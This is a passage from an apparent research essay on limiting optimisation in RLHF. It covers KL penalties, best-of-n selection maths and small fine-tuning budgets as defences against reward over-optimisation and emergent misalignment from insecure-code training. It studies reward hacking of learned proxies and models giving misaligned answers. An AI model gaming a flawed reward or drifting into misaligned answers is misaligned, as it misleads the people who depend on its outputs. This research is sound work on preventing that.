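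The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states that a stronger KL penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL, though training may take more steps to reach that KL. It also regards some over-optimisation as unavoidable when the reward is a learned model. The remedies it lists include larger language models and combining several reward models, an approach that *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) develops. Early stopping also remains in use. The method in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends trial runs when their KL grows too fast for several steps in a row.

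KL divergence doesn't measure how much a method has optimised. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increased KL far more than best-of-n did for the same progress. They also point out that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with only a small increase in KL, and that other changes can increase KL without affecting the reward at all.

### Changing the outputs without moving the weights

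Best-of-n leaves the weights exactly where they were. The system's outputs change anyway, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by their proxy score, and let $u$ be the fraction of the original model's answers that score below a given one. If there are no ties, selection multiplies that answer's probability by $n\,u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

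$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

for reverse KL. Averaging over the original model's answers instead gives a forward KL of $n - 1 - \ln n$.

| $n$ | Weight distance | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 0 | 1.8 | 12 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 5.9 | 992 |

Forward KL is large because best-of-n selection almost eliminates low-scoring answers. If the proxy scores honest answers slightly too low, best-of-n can nearly remove them without any training.

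The factor $n\,u^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so with $n=16$, an answer the model gives once in a million tries can become at most 16 times as likely. Limiting weight distance gives no comparable bound on how much more likely a rare answer can become.

How strongly to select for high-scoring answers depends on how good the reward model is. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) studies a softened version of best-of-n that sometimes picks a lower-scoring answer. Ordinary best-of-n is preferable when the reward model is perfect, but an intermediate amount of softening is best when it is imperfect, much as an intermediate stopping time is best in training.

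### What an imperfect limit is worth

There is still a good case for small budgets. In the insecure-code experiments, a lower learning rate or an early stop removed most of the misalignment, usually with little loss of task performance, and stopping reinforcement learning near the peak in true performance avoids most of the harm from a flawed reward. These measures take almost no extra computation, and customers of a fine-tuning service can often set the learning rate even when they can't add a KL penalty or save checkpoints. A small budget also limits changes that nobody thought to test for, which a defence aimed at a known problem may miss.

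I think this is a good reason to use small budgets by default, because reducing most accidental damage is worthwhile even if some remains. It is a weaker reason to rely on them without measuring misbehaviour. In the successful cases, somebody measured it to establish that the budget was small enough, and the number of steps that was safe when training on insecure code would have been far too many for medical advice.

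The remaining risk also grows with use. If the rate of misaligned answers on the eight questions fell in the same proportion as GPT-4o's alignment gap, it would drop from 7.5% to about 1.8%. A model that answered a million such questions would still give about 18,000 misaligned answers.
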